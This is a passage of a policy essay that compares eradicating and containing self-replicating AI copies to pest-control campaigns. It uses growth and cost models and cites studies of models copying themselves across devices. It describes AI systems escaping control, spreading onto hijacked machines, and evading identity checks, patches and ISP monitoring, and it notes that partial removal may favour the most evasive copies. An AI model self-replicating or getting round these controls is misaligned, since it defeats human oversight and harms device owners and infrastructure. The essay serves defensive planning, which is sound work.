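If removal takes longer than this limit, eradication fails at the present removal capacity. If it takes only slightly less time, eradication succeeds very slowly. Starting from 10,000 copies that would double weekly without removal, defenders who need five days per copy would get down to the last one in about three months, while those who need nine days would take about two years.

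The best available estimate of *T* is rough. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a small AI model spreading across household devices to have a "doubling time of days". Their team at the AI company Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split one of Google's downloadable models across them. The model ran, but at less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

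The estimate describes a replicator that Zhou and Freeman did not manage to build. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Only larger models copied themselves from start to finish, and they did so on a simplified network with some security steps removed. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would catch up by the end of 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters, running on more powerful machines, has already copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents.

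If the number of AI copies would double every three days if left alone, defenders have a little over four days to find and remove the average copy if the population is to shrink. After the Conficker computer worm's peak, the average infected machine stayed infected for about two years. At that pace, the AI population would shrink only if it took more than about 17 months to double.

An average removal time can also be misleading. Suppose 95% of copies run on rented servers, where they last five days on average, and 5% run on home devices, where they last 60. The overall average is under eight days, which passes the test for weekly doubling. But if the copies on home devices mostly spread to other home devices, their number will still double about every eight days, and they will soon outnumber the rest. Defenders therefore need to apply the test to each kind of machine separately.

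The test assumes that removal takes no longer as the population grows, which is unlikely if the number of investigators is fixed. If copies double weekly, a team that can remove 100 a day can keep the population from growing only while it is at most about 1,000. A population that starts from a single copy would reach that size in ten weeks.

A very small population may die out by luck even if it fails the test. Suppose copies double weekly and defenders take 15 days to remove each one, which is too slow. If copies succeed or fail independently, a population that starts from one copy still has a 67% chance of dying out, because defenders may catch all of the first few copies before they spread. If it starts from ten copies, the chance is 2%.

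Slowing the spread of copies also helps. If identity checks at cloud companies lengthen the doubling time from a week to a month, the acceptable removal time rises from 10 days to 43. A government that fails the growth test can therefore start with containment and return to eradication once the copies are spreading slowly enough.

### The cost test

Let *E* be the cost of an eradication campaign, *p* its chance of success, *a* the discount rate and *r* the average number of times a year somebody releases the AI again after it is gone. Let *c* be the yearly cost of containment, including the damage the remaining copies do.

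If the government repeats failed campaigns until one works, it spends *E*/*p* on average for each success. It pays that amount now and again after every new release. Since a cost that recurs every year has a present value of the yearly amount divided by *a*, the present value of the eradication policy is

(*E*/*p*)(1 + *r*/*a*).

Containment has a present value of *c*/*a*. Multiplying both by *a* shows that containment is cheaper when

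*c* < (*E*/*p*)(*a* + *r*).

Suppose a campaign costs $2 billion and has a 50% chance of success, and the discount rate is 4%.

| New releases after eradication | Containment is cheaper if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $0.16 billion a year |
| One every ten years | $0.56 billion a year |
| One every two years | $2.16 billion a year |
| One a month | $48 billion a year |

The rate of new releases, *r*, affects the result more than any other number in the test. If somebody stole the only copy of a secret model, *r* might be close to zero. If anyone can download the model, *r* could be several a year, and eradication would become a permanent program. Dahlsten raised the same objection to eradicating pests that have a base nearby.

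Assuming that governments repeat failed campaigns is less restrictive than it looks. The threshold is the same if they try once and then contain the AI after a failure. But the test makes several other simplifications:

- Campaigns finish immediately and the AI does no damage while they last.
- A failed campaign doesn't change the chance that the next one will succeed.
- Watching for new releases costs nothing.
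- Every new release costs as much to eradicate as the original population.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because defenders might catch a new release while it is still small. If they can eradicate a new release for $50 million with a 90% chance of success, and there is one release every two years, the threshold falls from $2.16 billion to about $0.19 billion a year. A fast response can therefore make eradication affordable even when releases are common. On a small scale, the same was true at Australia's ports, where eight separate fire ant arrivals did not make eradication pointless.

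The size of *c* is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a network of hijacked computers running AI could cause billions of dollars in damage (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). If containment still left costs of $3 billion a year, eradication would be cheaper as long as releases were more than about 17 months apart.

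Two days after the warning became news, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts doubted such a network could take over the internet. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in recent incidents had done what their training taught them to do, in test environments with very lax security. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents had goals of their own, but a weaker reason to expect little damage, because a worm without goals can still do expensive damage.

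### Adding a catastrophe

The cost test so far leaves out the small chance that surviving copies cause an enormous loss. Suppose containment costs $1 billion a year and somebody releases the AI again every two years. Containment is then cheaper than eradication, because its cost is below the $2.16 billion threshold. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the contained copies cause a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. That raises *c* to $11 billion and makes eradication much cheaper.

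In this example, the choice between containment and eradication changes when the yearly chance of catastrophe passes about 0.012%, or one in 8,600. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. Two planners could agree on every other number and still disagree about eradication because one thinks the chance is one in 1,000 and the other thinks it is one in 100,000.

The catastrophe term should include only the risk that eradication would remove. If each new release takes three months to clear, the AI will still be loose about 11% of the time, so eradication avoids about $8.9 billion of expected loss a year instead of $10 billion, which doesn't change the answer. But if a company or a hostile government would keep running an equally dangerous model anyway, eradicating the loose copies might remove very little of the risk.

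Eradication isn't always the better choice, even when the catastrophe term is large. With *c* at $11 billion, containment becomes cheaper again if there are more than about 2.7 new releases a year. It also becomes cheaper if the eradication campaign itself does enough harm. Suppose the only way to remove every copy is to shut down much of the internet, at a cost of $1 trillion and with a 50% chance of success. With no new releases, the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would have to be above about 0.8% to justify the shutdown. With one release every two years, it would have to be almost 11%.

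### Where the comparison with insects fails

Several lessons from pest control apply to AI with little change. The longer a population goes unnoticed, the harder it is to remove. Survivors and new arrivals can undo a nearly complete eradication campaign. Defenders also depend on private owners of land or computers, who may refuse to help.

Slow the Spread's method of removing colonies far ahead of the front has no direct equivalent for self-replicating AI. The copies have no geographic front, since a copy in one country can start the next one on another continent.

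Defenders may still be able to focus on the copies that spread the most. Suppose 5% of copies run on powerful servers and start 80% of all new copies. If defenders keep those servers clear, the remaining copies grow at a fifth of the original rate, and the doubling time rises from 7 days to 35. This is similar to treating outlying colonies first, but defenders couldn't find the most productive copies on a map and would need another way to identify them.

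#### Stored copies

Weights on an unplugged disk use no computing power and send no traffic. They resemble weed seeds in the soil, except that seeds eventually die and a file can last as long as somebody keeps it. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that even if only a small group received a dangerous model's weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

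The growth test counts only running copies, so stored copies belong in the cost test as a source of new releases. If 1,000 people each hold a stored copy and each has a 0.1% chance of starting it in a given year, *r* is 1. With the earlier figures, these copies alone raise the threshold for containment to $4.16 billion a year, and destroying every running copy would not change it.

#### Copies that change

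The spongy moth model assumes constant yearly damage per square kilometre. An AI's damage could grow even if the number of copies stayed the same, because the copies might learn new methods of attack or replace themselves with a better model. The ability to plan is a serious addition to a worm, since Conficker could not choose a new method when an old one stopped working. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* nonetheless played down self-replicating AI as "more a worm with a planner attached". In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a small model got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware.

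If the cost of containment grows by a fraction *h* each year, its present value is *c*/(*a* − *h*) instead of *c*/*a*. With a 4% discount rate and costs that grow by 2% a year, the threshold for containment halves, from $2.16 billion to $1.08 billion. If costs grow by 4% a year or more forever, the present value of containment costs is infinite and eradication is better at any finite price. No cost grows forever, but a few decades of rapid growth would have much the same effect.

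#### Defences that work everywhere at once

Fire ant crews have to spread bait on every infested hectare, but a software company can send the same update to millions of computers in a day. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, because so many organisations relied on the same few providers. Ortutay cites the incident as an example of the internet's vulnerability. It also shows that a defensive update could reach computers around the world and could do widespread harm if released hastily.

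If one update can remove every copy on a given kind of machine, the cost of a campaign depends more on how many kinds of machine the copies use than on how many copies there are. There might then be no equivalent of the spongy moth's 195-kilometre limit, above which eradication costs too much. But updates miss machines whose owners don't install them and cheap devices whose makers have stopped issuing them. An AI can also switch to another security flaw. The model that crossed three continents exploited a different flaw on each machine it broke into, so a single patch would have blocked only one step of its route.

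#### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws, watch networks and examine suspicious machines, which could shorten *L*. Attackers can use the same abilities to shorten *T*. If both times fall by half, the result of the growth test does not change, so the effect of AI depends on which side improves faster.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that an AI sent to hunt rogue copies would probably have to be as unconstrained as they are. It also describes "digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). These simple programs would quickly occupy spare computers and compete with the rogue AI for resources. Native ants similarly help keep fire ants from returning. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a capable AI, and if they could, somebody would eventually have to remove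 them too.

### What a barrier would be

Holding an insect front in place usually makes sense only at a bottleneck, such as Panama for the screwworm. For AI, a bottleneck would be a service or component that copies need and only a few organisations control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites where people find online work. It also notes that shutting down an AI is fairly easy if it is confined to data centres and much harder if it has spread to personal computers.

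| Bottleneck | Possible control | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Verify customers and close suspicious accounts | Stolen accounts; household devices |
| AI chips | Make chips that stop working unless someone renews a licence | Older chips without the feature |
| Payment and online work services | Require proof that the account holder is human | Human accomplices; stolen money |
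| Companies that sell access to AI models | Cut off accounts that behave like replicators | Downloadable models |
| Internet providers | Look for unusual transfers of large files and isolate the customer | Slow transfers; downloads from public sites |

Data centres are probably the most valuable bottleneck, because household devices have so little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines, most of them cheap TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in five standard servers. An AI on two million TV boxes could therefore double its computing power by breaking into five such servers. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through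 commercial data centres.

Keeping copies out of data centres would limit their computing power, but it would not prevent all of the harm they could do. Criminals already use hijacked household devices to send spam and flood websites with traffic, which takes very little computing power. Hospitals and power companies would still need their own protection.

A single barrier also can't stop every kind of replicator. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few small text files and rely on an outside AI model to think. Such an agent can copy itself without moving any weights, so an internet provider would have no large file to notice, but the company that sells access to the model can cut it off. An AI that carries its own weights doesn't need that company, but it has to move or download a very large file. Defenders would have to watch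 both routes, and an agent that learned to use a downloadable model could switch between them.

Many of these controls have no clear legal basis. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six points at which someone could interrupt an AI system and finds that no legal instrument in force covers three of them: the servers, the chips and the power supply. Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, but not what the owner runs on them. The US ash borer quarantine had a similar gap, because it didn't cover private firewood.

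### The case for never settling for containment

The best reason to keep trying to eradicate replicating AI is that containment leaves some chance of a catastrophe every year. A 0.1% yearly chance adds up to about 5% over 50 years, and more if the copies improve. The choice to contain may also become irreversible once the copies have spread too widely to eradicate.

Containment could also make the copies harder to control. Defenders remove the ones they can find, so the survivors are those that hide best or spread fastest. If copies differ and pass on their differences, years of partial removal would favour the most evasive ones, much as repeated spraying can favour insects that resist an insecticide. *Personality self-replicators* warns that such evolution could make the threat escalate quickly.

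*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* comes close to arguing for complete removal. It predicts that recovery would be much easier if defenders neutralised the AI completely. A surviving AI would probably stay hidden, and people would be tempted to turn the disabled systems back on, which could let it spread again. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. According to the paper, the cost makes such a drastic step unlikely unless the damage had been close to existential.

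That cost weakens the argument, and so does the growth test. If defenders take 20 days to remove copies that double weekly, refusing to accept containment won't make them faster. Eradication remained the goal of the mirex campaign against fire ants for years while the infested area grew fivefold. The argument is much stronger as a reason to prevent releases and to respond within days, when a campaign is cheap and likely to succeed. *The Closing Window* supports acting early for a related reason. If a dangerous model's weights become public and the model can run on computers that nobody monitors, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

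### The case for planning containment now

Governments might have no choice but to contain replicating AI. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), nobody would have the authority to shut down a population of AI agents that had spread across many organisations' systems. Copies that a company believed it had shut down could keep running unnoticed. If a government waits until eradication has failed to consider containment, the copies will keep multiplying while officials argue over who may disconnect which systems.

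Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, predicts that the internet will become a complex ecology of attacking and defending AI agents, some of which sustain themselves on other people's computers beyond human control. The prediction is based partly on an experiment in which an AI worm found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited those it found 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. The whole sequence succeeded in about 37% of attempts. At that rate, the worm population would grow only if each copy made about three attempts before defenders removed it. The success rate is likely to rise, but the copying step relied on ready-made tools, so the worm was less independent than the figure suggests.

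Protecting likely targets is useful whatever happens to the copies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop a hostile AI as it tries to do harm, the same defences would work against criminals, hostile states and AI that anyone can download. Controls on AI developers can't do all of that. The main problem is that nobody knows whether such defences could stop an AI much more capable than its targets' defenders. The defences would be more reliable against the small, slow replicators that Zhou and Freeman describe.

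The main objection to planning for containment is that the plan could become an excuse. An AI company might take fewer precautions if it expected governments to manage an escape, and officials might abandon a difficult eradication campaign early because containment was ready as an easier option. Having no plan would probably do more harm, though, because most containment measures also help eradication. Identity checks lengthen the doubling time, and monitoring by internet providers shortens the time to find a copy. The two policies conflict mainly over how much to spend on finding the last copies and whether to disrupt services that people depend on.

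Governments could reduce the risk of giving up too early by agreeing on triggers before an AI escapes. They might decide, for example, to move money from hunting copies to protecting data centres and hospitals if removal times stayed above *T*/0.693 for three months with every available investigator at work. The plan could also require them to resume eradication if replication slowed enough to pass the test, or if new evidence raised the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Investigators would have to measure *T* and *L* from the first day, including how long each copy had been running before anyone found it.
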